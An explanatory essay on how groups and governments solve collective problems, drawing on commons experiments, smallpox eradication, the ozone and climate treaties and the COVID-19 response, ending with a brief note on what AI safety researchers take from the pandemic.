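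Laboratory experiments suggest that groups manage shared resources better when they can talk and choose their own rules. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups share a resource they could easily overuse. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another earned about a fifth of what was possible, while those that could talk and had chosen their own system of fines earned about 90%. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* describes another experiment, in which Walker and colleagues let people vote on a compulsory way of sharing a resource. Voting made the groups much more efficient, and requiring everyone to agree worked better than majority rule.

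Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that people are bound to ruin whatever they share. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because although she studied failures too, communities that ruined their pastures centuries ago have left fewer records than those that kept them. Her conditions are also hard to meet for a global catastrophic risk. The villagers of Törbel knew one another, could count cows and had bad years to learn from. With an engineered pandemic, the danger may come from almost anyone in the world, monitors may not know where to look, and a small penalty for a first offence could come too late. Her conditions may be more useful for the parts of the problem that resemble a village, such as a few dozen laboratories that handle the same dangerous viruses and inspect one another.

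### Voting to protect people who can't vote

Unlike the members of a treaty or a village, future generations can't repay those who help them. *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a version of the €120 game in which success paid for planting oak trees that would benefit people later. None of the eleven groups reached the target, and they contributed €57 on average. When the reward went to the players themselves, seven of ten groups succeeded in one version and four of ten in another.

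In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) found a rule under which people did protect their successors. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players, but those who had held back gained nothing from it. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

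Even so, 68% of the players took 10 units or fewer, but only four of the 18 pools that had a second group waiting survived the first group, and no full pool reached a fourth group. One player who takes 20 units ruins the pool even if the other four take exactly 10 each. If each player independently has a 68% chance of taking 10 or fewer, all five will do so only about 15% of the time (0.68⁵).

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the middle proposal. All twenty pools survived through every generation. Voting helped partly because only three of the five players had to be restrained, which happens about 81% of the time if each player has the same 68% chance of restraint. The players also became more restrained. Under voting, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, probably because they no longer feared that someone else would take more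 and make their sacrifice pointless. At 88%, a restrained majority forms about 99% of the time.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with 415 people recruited online. They told some players that the limit was 40 units and others only that it was between 30 and 50. Voting protected later groups in both cases, and uncertainty about the limit didn't significantly reduce cooperation. This differs from the poker chip experiment, perhaps because those students paid for chips to protect themselves, whereas players in this game held back to benefit later groups. The stakes were also tiny, with bonuses capped at a dollar. Balmford and colleagues note that voting can backfire when people elect representatives to decide for them, as they do in most democracies.

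The vote must also bind everyone. In another version of the game, Hauser and colleagues bound three of the five players to the median of their three proposals and let the other two take as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, 84% of pools survived fifteen generations when the vote bound all five players, and 1.5% did when it bound only three. A government can bind all its citizens to the result of a vote, including those who lost, but countries that stay out of a treaty can do as they like, as the two unbound players could.

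## Why has the world done better on smallpox and ozone than on climate?

Although nobody can compel countries to cooperate, they have eradicated smallpox and almost stopped making the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. They have also promised several times to limit climate change, but emissions have kept rising. Largely the same governments handled all three problems, so general incompetence can't explain the difference.

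### Searching for every case

Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught its severe form, and roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the 1950s most rich countries had eliminated it at home but were still vaccinating against imported cases. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it everywhere. WHO's members agreed the next year but provided little money or staff. The United States was putting its effort into a malaria campaign that later failed.

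In 1965 the United States agreed to support smallpox eradication as well, and in 1966 WHO's members approved an intensified programme that would take $2.4 million a year from the regular budget. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran it, recalled that the proposal received only two votes more than it needed. By his account, WHO's director-general thought eradication impossible and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame.

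When the programme began in January 1967, smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and was endemic in about thirty countries. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States gave money and ran the campaign in west and central Africa. Both superpowers had selfish reasons to help. A traveller from India had started an outbreak in Moscow a few years earlier, and Americans were spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks for a disease they no longer had. The two countries didn't need to trust each other much, since neither could gain an advantage by letting smallpox survive.

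The plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with two-way radios where the cases were, then vaccinated the people around each case. Within about six months smallpox had disappeared from the region, although fewer than half of its people had received the vaccine.

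This could work because smallpox patients rarely infect anyone before they look ill, and the vaccine usually works even a few days after exposure. Suppose each patient infects five others when nobody is immune. Mass vaccination has to protect more than four in five people across the whole country to bring that number below one. A team that quickly protects nine in ten of the few dozen people around each patient brings the average down to half an infection, so the outbreak halves every two or three weeks.

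WHO made this approach, called surveillance and containment, the centre of the campaign. In India, health workers repeatedly searched about 100 million households, paid rewards for reports of new cases and posted guards at infected houses. Some also vaccinated people by force. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensified programme cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. Eradication saved the world more than $1 billion a year, so the programme paid for itself within about four months.

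Several features of smallpox made it easier to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it couldn't persist in animals. The rash was easy to recognise, survivors were immune, and a single dose of vaccine gave years of protection. The recognisable rash was the most useful of these features, and polio has no equivalent, because most people who catch it have no symptoms. The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and is still unfinished.

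Although the superpowers cooperated against smallpox, the Soviet Union also produced it as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme. He later said that the end of routine vaccination made smallpox more attractive as a weapon. Nobody was checking secret laboratories in the way that health workers could check villages for patients.

### From spray cans to a treaty

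In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sunlight that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that Americans responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in sprays.

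European governments refused to follow. Britain earned money from exporting CFCs and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. As late as 1985, European leaders were accusing the Americans of scare-mongering. That year scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. In 1986 the American firm DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but DuPont was making progress on substitutes and could expect to sell more of them if every country had to switch.

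In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed that rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal to cut use by 95% and a European one to freeze it. Poorer countries got ten extra years, during which they could increase their use up to a limit. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a factory couldn't escape the rules by moving to one of them and exporting back.

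China and India still held out, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem. They joined after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching. The fund has since provided billions of dollars. At the same 1990 meeting, members agreed to phase out CFCs entirely in rich countries by 2000. By 2009, 196 governments had ratified the treaty (Gary Libecap, *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, 2013).

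The treaty's scientific panel concluded in its 2022 assessment that members had phased out nearly 99% of the substances it restricts. The panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty has also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced about half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

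### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein argues that the ozone and climate treaties had different outcomes mainly because the United States expected different gains from them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced the ozone figures below in the 1980s, and the climate figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

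| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows Montreal | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The US makes Montreal's cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Everyone follows Kyoto | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| The US makes Kyoto's cuts alone | about zero | $325 billion |

(The first two rows are in 1985 dollars and the others in 1990 dollars.)

On these figures, protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country helped. Sunstein therefore argues that ozone wasn't a standard collective action problem, at least for the country that mattered most. But the EPA's forecasts show why the United States still needed a treaty. The agency expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if the United States alone made Montreal's cuts, and 1.2% if every country did. Acting alone would have delayed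 the damage somewhat, but other countries' CFCs would eventually have caused nearly all of it.

The size of the contrast shouldn't be taken too literally, because the EPA counted skin cancers avoided up to 2165 and, as Sunstein notes, American officials chose a low discount rate. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 14 cents today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and less than a cent at 5%. The ozone treaty is still a very good bargain in a rough tally for the whole world up to 2060, which Sunstein bases on a Canadian study. That tally puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a ratio of about five to one, compared with 170 to one in the EPA's figures for the United States.

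Kyoto's benefits look tiny partly because the treaty would have done so little. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for developing countries and required only modest cuts from other countries. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade the right to emit. They estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits even for the world as a whole. The United States' refusal to join is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't pay for an effective climate treaty. Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would be in the world's interest.

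Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change. His objection is relevant to whether the United States should have joined, but less so to why it didn't, because Sunstein describes what American officials believed. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy.

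National character explains the difference poorly. As Orszag and Dinan point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse.

### Climate policy by its own targets

Kyoto's targets were easier to meet than they looked. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of its economy had already cut them by 30%. Germany's emissions had fallen sharply when East German industry closed after reunification. Even so, some countries were far off their targets. In 2003 Spain's emissions were 42% above their 1990 level, when its target allowed a 15% increase, and Canada's were up 24% when they were supposed to fall by 6%. Sunstein expected most of the EU's members to miss their targets.

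He turned out to be wrong. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first round had complied, nine of them by using credits for cuts made elsewhere. But governments could meet their targets without achieving much, because the United States never joined, Canada withdrew, and the 2008 financial crisis had lowered emissions almost everywhere.

The 2015 Paris Agreement set a more demanding goal, to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. It let each country choose its own pledge and included no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

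The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goal every year in its Emissions Gap Report. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the latest edition, published in October 2026. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since, so they are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

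Climate policy is failing by the standard governments set in Paris. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Warming has already reached about 1.4°C. On the best remaining path, it would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and then fall, but the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a 24% cut. If governments keep every current pledge, emissions will fall by only 11–15%.

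More hopefully, projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement. At the time, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C by the end of the century, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (Tạp chí Môi trường). Current policies now lead to 2.8°C. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that keeping the pledges would limit warming to 2.6°C, and meeting governments' longer-term net-zero promises would limit it to 2.1°C.

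That improvement is real, but smaller than optimists sometimes claim. Claims that the world was once heading for 4 or 5°C usually rely on a scenario of enormous growth in coal use, which many energy researchers thought unlikely even then. Projections fell by 0.3°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but Inside Climate News, in *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, attributes a third of that drop to a change in UNEP's method rather than to climate action. In 2026, the estimate for current policies didn't improve, and the estimate for pledges rose from the 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). One of the report's authors explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) that it rose because the United States had left and UNEP had revised past emissions upwards.

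### What made clean energy cheap?

Much of the improvement comes from wind and solar power, which have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts predicted. If they became cheap for reasons unrelated to climate policy, that improvement was due to luck rather than to governments' competence.

Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total ever made. Installed capacity has grown more than a thousandfold since 2000, which is about ten doublings. Ten successive 20% drops would bring the price to about 11% of where it started (0.8¹⁰), which is roughly what happened.

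For many of those years solar power cost more than coal, so most buyers chose it only because governments paid part of the cost. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China supported its manufacturers. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012. The figure is uncertain because falling prices also attract buyers and nobody can observe a world without the subsidies. But solar power would probably be much more expensive today if governments had not supported it.

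The treaties are harder to credit. Germany and Japan had started before the Paris Agreement, and China wanted an export industry as well as cleaner air. Balkan Green Energy News reports in *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* that UNEP gives the agreement a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy. But UNEP is hardly neutral, and an improvement that follows a treaty might have happened without it.

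Studies of individual policies provide better evidence, because researchers can compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined evaluations of 21 schemes that charge for carbon emissions and found that most had cut emissions, typically by 5% to 21%. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and could link them to only 63 sharp falls in emissions, which averaged 19%. Climate policy can therefore cut emissions substantially, but researchers detected no large effect from most of the policies they examined.

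Governments also helped make CFC substitutes cheap. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when the threat of further American regulation faded, and resumed in 1986 as a treaty became more likely. Regulation then created a market for the substitutes, and the switch cost less than forecast. The cheap substitutes are therefore weak evidence that ozone was an easy problem, because they were partly a result of the treaty.

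### Were the successes just easy problems?

The three problems differ in ways that people could mostly have seen beforehand.

| | Smallpox | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $300 million in all | $21 billion for the US, by the EPA's estimate | $325 billion for the US under Kyoto alone, by one estimate |
| Who bears it | Mainly affected countries, which also gained the most | CFC makers and users, who could switch | Fuel producers and nearly everyone who uses energy |
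| Who must take part | Every country with the disease | A few producers at first, later nearly everyone | The G20 countries, for 76% of emissions |
| Substitutes | Not needed, since a vaccine existed | Close to ready in 1987 | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel, cement and farming |
| Checking | Visible rash and scars | Few factories, and CFCs show up in the air | Good for fuel, poor for forests and methane |
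| Delay before benefits | A few years | Decades | Decades to centuries |

The number of countries that need to act doesn't explain much of the difference. Smallpox eradication needed every affected country, including some at war, whereas about twenty large economies could deal with most of climate change. Checking compliance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, since governments know fairly well how much fuel each country burns. The delay between action and benefit makes climate change harder to address, but people who gave up CFCs in the 1990s are also waiting decades for the ozone layer to recover.

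The biggest differences seem to be how much a country gains from its own effort relative to the cost, and who loses. Eradicating smallpox threatened few people's livelihoods. CFC makers could sell something else, and most other people only had to buy a different spray can or refrigerator. Cutting greenhouse gases threatens whole industries and regions, which can organise against it, and affects what people drive, eat and heat their homes with. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) similarly said that a solution would involve virtually every kind of economic activity. But three cases can't show how much each difference matters, because climate is harder than the other two in several of these ways at once.

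Libecap argues that countries are less likely to agree when the science is uncertain, when they value the result differently, when some have information that others lack, and when they expect cheating or newcomers. He counts the treaty on trade in endangered species among the generally successful efforts, but finds no effective agreement to limit catches of many valuable fish that migrate across oceans, such as tuna. He cites an estimate that better management of the world's fisheries could be worth $50 billion a year or more. But fishing boats can register under the flag of a country that hasn't accepted the limits, so a country that limits its catch may leave more fish for others.

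The Montreal Protocol fits Libecap's first condition less well. A panel set up by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1988, after countries had signed the treaty. Those countries acted on a strong suspicion, perhaps because limiting CFCs cost little. Libecap's general principle, that leaders cooperate when it serves their domestic interests, could also be used to explain any outcome after the fact. It is useful only when someone works out those interests in advance, as the EPA did for ozone.

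Smallpox and ozone look easier than climate on most of the features that could have been judged in advance, but neither was easy. Eradicating smallpox was one of the best investments in history, yet WHO's members left the programme short of money for seven years while the disease killed up to two million people a year, and then almost voted down the budget. Earlier campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws had all failed. The ozone talks had made no progress for a decade and could still have failed.

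Both successes also depended on people designing things that didn't yet exist. The smallpox teams needed a vaccine that survived tropical heat, a two-pronged needle that a villager could learn to use in minutes, a way to find patients, and independent commissions to confirm that no cases remained. They also changed the plan when mass vaccination worked badly.

The designers of the ozone treaty had to deal with each group that might have wrecked it. The fund brought in poorer countries, and the trade rules made it costly to stay out. Nobody knew in 1987 how far cuts would have to go, so the treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. The United States had also regulated CFCs at home before it asked other countries to do so. With Kyoto, according to the Foreign Service Journal, an American administration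 instead tried to use international negotiations to lead domestic policy, which usually fails.

Climate negotiators copied little of this. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries and had no trade penalties. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because it let each decide how much to do. Some governments are now adding stronger incentives themselves. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which gives exporters a reason to cut emissions and their governments a reason to charge for carbon at home.

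Countries have used the ozone treaty itself to address one part of the climate problem. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs, called HFCs, don't harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut their use by 80% or more over about three decades. China and India accepted binding limits on a later schedule, and the US Senate approved the deal in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The scientific panel estimated that the deal would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, at least ten times what Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto. It shows that countries deadlocked over climate change as a whole could agree on a part of it, but HFCs come from few producers and have substitutes, so it isn't evidence that the same design would work for coal or oil.

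## What did COVID-19 show about collective decisions under pressure?

Governments spent decades negotiating over ozone and climate but had only weeks to decide how to respond to COVID-19. Nearly every country faced the same virus at about the same time and could read the same reports, so their results are easier to compare than those of different treaties.

### From the first reports to the lockdowns

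| Date | What people knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan reports a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | Taiwan starts checking passengers from Wuhan |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | US government scientists and Moderna start designing a vaccine |
| 20–23 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | China locks down Wuhan |
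| 30 January | The virus is in eighteen other countries | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 4–6 February | Cases keep rising in China | South Korea approves a commercial test; the US ships one that often fails |
| 21–23 February | Italy finds cases with no known link to China | Italy locks down eleven towns |
| 9–11 March | More than 110 countries have cases | Italy locks down nationally; WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
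| 16–23 March | Italian hospitals can't cope | Britain advises people to avoid contact, then orders them to stay at home |

WHO's members asked an independent panel to review the response. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) credits doctors in Wuhan with spotting the danger quickly but calls the official emergency procedures much too slow. It adds that too many countries then took a "wait and see" approach for a month. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel calling February 2020 "a lost month".

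The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* describes the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". It found that the governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared. The prime minister didn't chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, a magazine for British doctors.

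When infections double every three or four days, waiting a week means about four times as many. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 (RNZ, 2025). The estimated effect is smaller than fourfold, probably because people had already begun to avoid one another. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry also thought earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown unnecessary, so the delay may have restricted people's freedom as well as increasing deaths.

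The panel went further and called the pandemic preventable. Its evidence, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), was the low death toll in several countries that acted as soon as WHO declared the emergency. That shows a country could protect itself, but not that the world could have stopped a virus that had already reached nineteen countries and often spread from people without symptoms. Officials also remembered the swine flu of 2009, when they had bought large stocks of drugs and vaccine for a disease that turned out to be mild. But fear of overreacting is a poor excuse for not buying masks and tests in February, since both were cheap and could have been stored.

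### The best-prepared countries

The official count of COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021 was about 5.4 million. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number normally expected in those years. By September 2026, WHO put the full toll at 20 million or more, with over $10 trillion in economic losses (Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026)).

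Excess death rates varied widely among rich countries. WHO estimates that in the first two years of the pandemic, the United States had 140 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year and Britain had 109. Australia and New Zealand each had about 28 fewer deaths per 100,000 a year than normal, partly because social distancing also suppressed influenza. Both could close their borders easily because they are islands, but Britain is an island too. Many Australians and New Zealanders caught the virus later, but by then most had been able to get a vaccine.

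How countries rank on pandemic deaths can depend on the period measured. Sweden relied more on voluntary measures than its neighbours and had many more deaths than Norway in 2020. But several estimates put Sweden's total excess deaths through the end of 2022 among the lowest in Europe.

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.

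The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories, laws and written plans, and gave little indication of whether its leaders would use them. It also averaged strengths and weaknesses, so the United States came first overall despite ranking 175th for access to health care. Suppose one country has a 95% chance of detecting an outbreak in time and a 35% chance of acting once it has, while another has a 60% chance of each. The first has the higher average, 65% against 60%. But a country has to do both, and the first has a 33% chance of that, compared with 36% for the second.

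Jorge Ledesma and colleagues defended the index in 2023. They pointed out that poor countries had failed to count many of their COVID-19 deaths and had younger populations, which made them look more successful than they were. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. Several of them had worked on the index, but the adjustments are reasonable. Even so, a high score may partly reflect wealth, and the United States still did far worse than its first-place ranking implied.

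A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that trust helped explain infection rates, but preparedness scores didn't. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between citizens would have cut them by about 40%. Trust may also be a sign of something else, such as honest administration. Either way, a government can't build it in the weeks after a virus arrives.

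### Vaccines in eleven months

The United States and South Korea confirmed their first cases at almost the same time. By the end of February, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people, while the United States had tested a few thousand at most. The American public health agency's test kits were faulty, and regulators didn't let most other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Health authorities were also slow to correct their advice. WHO told the public in March that COVID-19 was not airborne, did not recommend masks for general use until June, and did not clearly state until 2021 that the virus could spread through the air across a room. Some governments were also too cautious for too long. A 2023 review found that pupils lost about a third of a school year's learning.

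Vaccine development went much better. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Decades of research on messenger RNA and the open sharing of the genome both helped. Governments also sped up manufacturing. A company normally waits for trial results before building a factory, because most candidate vaccines fail. In 2020 the US government committed about $18 billion to several candidates at once, so that production could start before anybody knew which would work.

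Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the total at only 2.5 million up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. The estimates differ because the researchers made different assumptions about how deadly the virus was, how far it would have spread without vaccines and how well the vaccines worked. On either estimate, the vaccines were well worth the money spent on them.

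Governments spent too little on vaccines, their greatest success in the pandemic, judged by what people would pay for them. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 the value of building enough extra capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year. The world would finish vaccinating more than four months sooner, and each extra course would bring $576 to $989 in benefits, while courses were selling for $6 to $40. Manufacturers would get roughly the same price for a dose if they delivered it months later, so they had little reason to pay for speed, even though it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars to everyone else. The estimate assumes that factories could have found enough materials and skilled staff, which were scarce.

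Rich countries bought vaccines first, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX, the scheme set up to supply them, had planned to deliver two billion doses that year but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022, partly because India, its main supplier, stopped exporting vaccines when its own epidemic became severe. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

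Governments also got money to households faster than most people would have predicted. US poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2021, during an economic crisis. It rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the payments ended. The haste also helped fraudsters take an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Overall, governments were better at solving problems that money could fix quickly than at recognising danger early or sharing scarce resources.

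### What countries have done since

In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. If a pandemic that costs $10 trillion comes once a century, the average loss is $100 billion a year, so the funding would pay for itself if it cut that loss by just over a tenth. Donors set up the Pandemic Fund that year to help fill the gap, but it has attracted roughly $3 billion in total. Other improvements include a WHO centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks and a programme that teaches manufacturers in poorer countries to make messenger RNA vaccines. But in August 2025 the United States, which had gained most from such vaccines, cancelled 22 projects to develop new ones.

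WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They got it through by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that scientists develop from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains the dispute, although its title wrongly says the treaty has been signed. Wealthier countries want an open database, because quick access to the virus's genome helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines. Poorer countries remember how those vaccines were shared out, and want guaranteed supplies in return for their data. Some propose a database open only to users who sign a contract with WHO.

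Both sides would gain from a deal, but one has to contribute first. A country gives up its bargaining power when it uploads a genome, and the vaccine arrives months later, when the maker's own government may want every dose. A promise made before a pandemic is therefore worth little unless something enforces it. WHO already runs a similar system for influenza, in which companies that use the shared samples agree to supply part of what they make. This suggests the problem can be solved, though no pandemic has yet tested whether those companies would deliver.

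The members missed their own May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of their citizens a few years earlier. In November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they were aiming for May 2027. Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

The United States will probably stay outside the WHO's pandemic pathogen deal. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that the US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026 and that the country has also rejected recent changes to the rules on reporting outbreaks. An agreement to share vaccines is much less useful without the country where Pfizer and Moderna are based.

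The US government has done more about laboratory safety. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or more contagious, often so that scientists know which natural changes to look for. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, but the possibility of a leak was enough reason to review this research. In July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for research it classes as dangerous. The ban covers making pathogens spread more easily or evade immunity, reviving extinct ones such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules.

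Under the new policy, institutions must check all their life sciences research instead of relying on a list of pathogens, and an independent body will review borderline projects (Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the policy will hinder work on future outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict (Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议*, 2026). The same article reports that forty projects halted in 2025 will stay halted. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Privately funded work remains largely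 outside the ban, and the policy itself states that stopping it would require a new law, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The government has acted on the warning six years late and may have restricted the wrong experiments.

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing the improved system. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November 2026, six months after the epidemic began. The death toll passed 6,000 by the end of the month (Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026)), making it the second-deadliest Ebola epidemic on record.

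Health agencies have achieved a good deal against Ebola. A joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) says that the number of testing laboratories has grown from two to more than two dozen and that the outbreak is under control in most of the places it hit first. But 400 to 500 people were still falling ill each week, and two-thirds of the deaths were occurring outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding patients too late. Fighting has repeatedly forced teams to leave. Responding to Ebola in these conditions is much harder than responding to COVID-19 was in London in February 2020, so slow progress against Ebola is weaker evidence of incompetence.

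The lack of a vaccine is harder to excuse. The licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different species of the virus, and teams began giving an experimental one to patients' contacts only on 30 November, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Scientists have known of the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but it had caused only two small outbreaks before this one, so companies had no commercial reason to finish a vaccine. Prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, like those in the American biodefence plan that Congress never fully funded, are meant for such cases.

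### How AI researchers read it

Some researchers hope AI will advance gradually, so that people have time to notice problems and fix them. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020), an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, split this reasoning into three parts and checked each against the pandemic.

Before COVID-19, people had dealt with a related virus, SARS, in 2003. Krakovna argues that the lessons didn't carry over well because the new virus behaved differently, above all by spreading from people without symptoms. People could likewise learn from experience with weaker AI systems, but more capable ones could behave differently too.

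Western countries had at least a month's warning in which to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. Krakovna finds this discouraging because the precautions were cheap and the danger was familiar, whereas the danger from advanced AI is less tangible.

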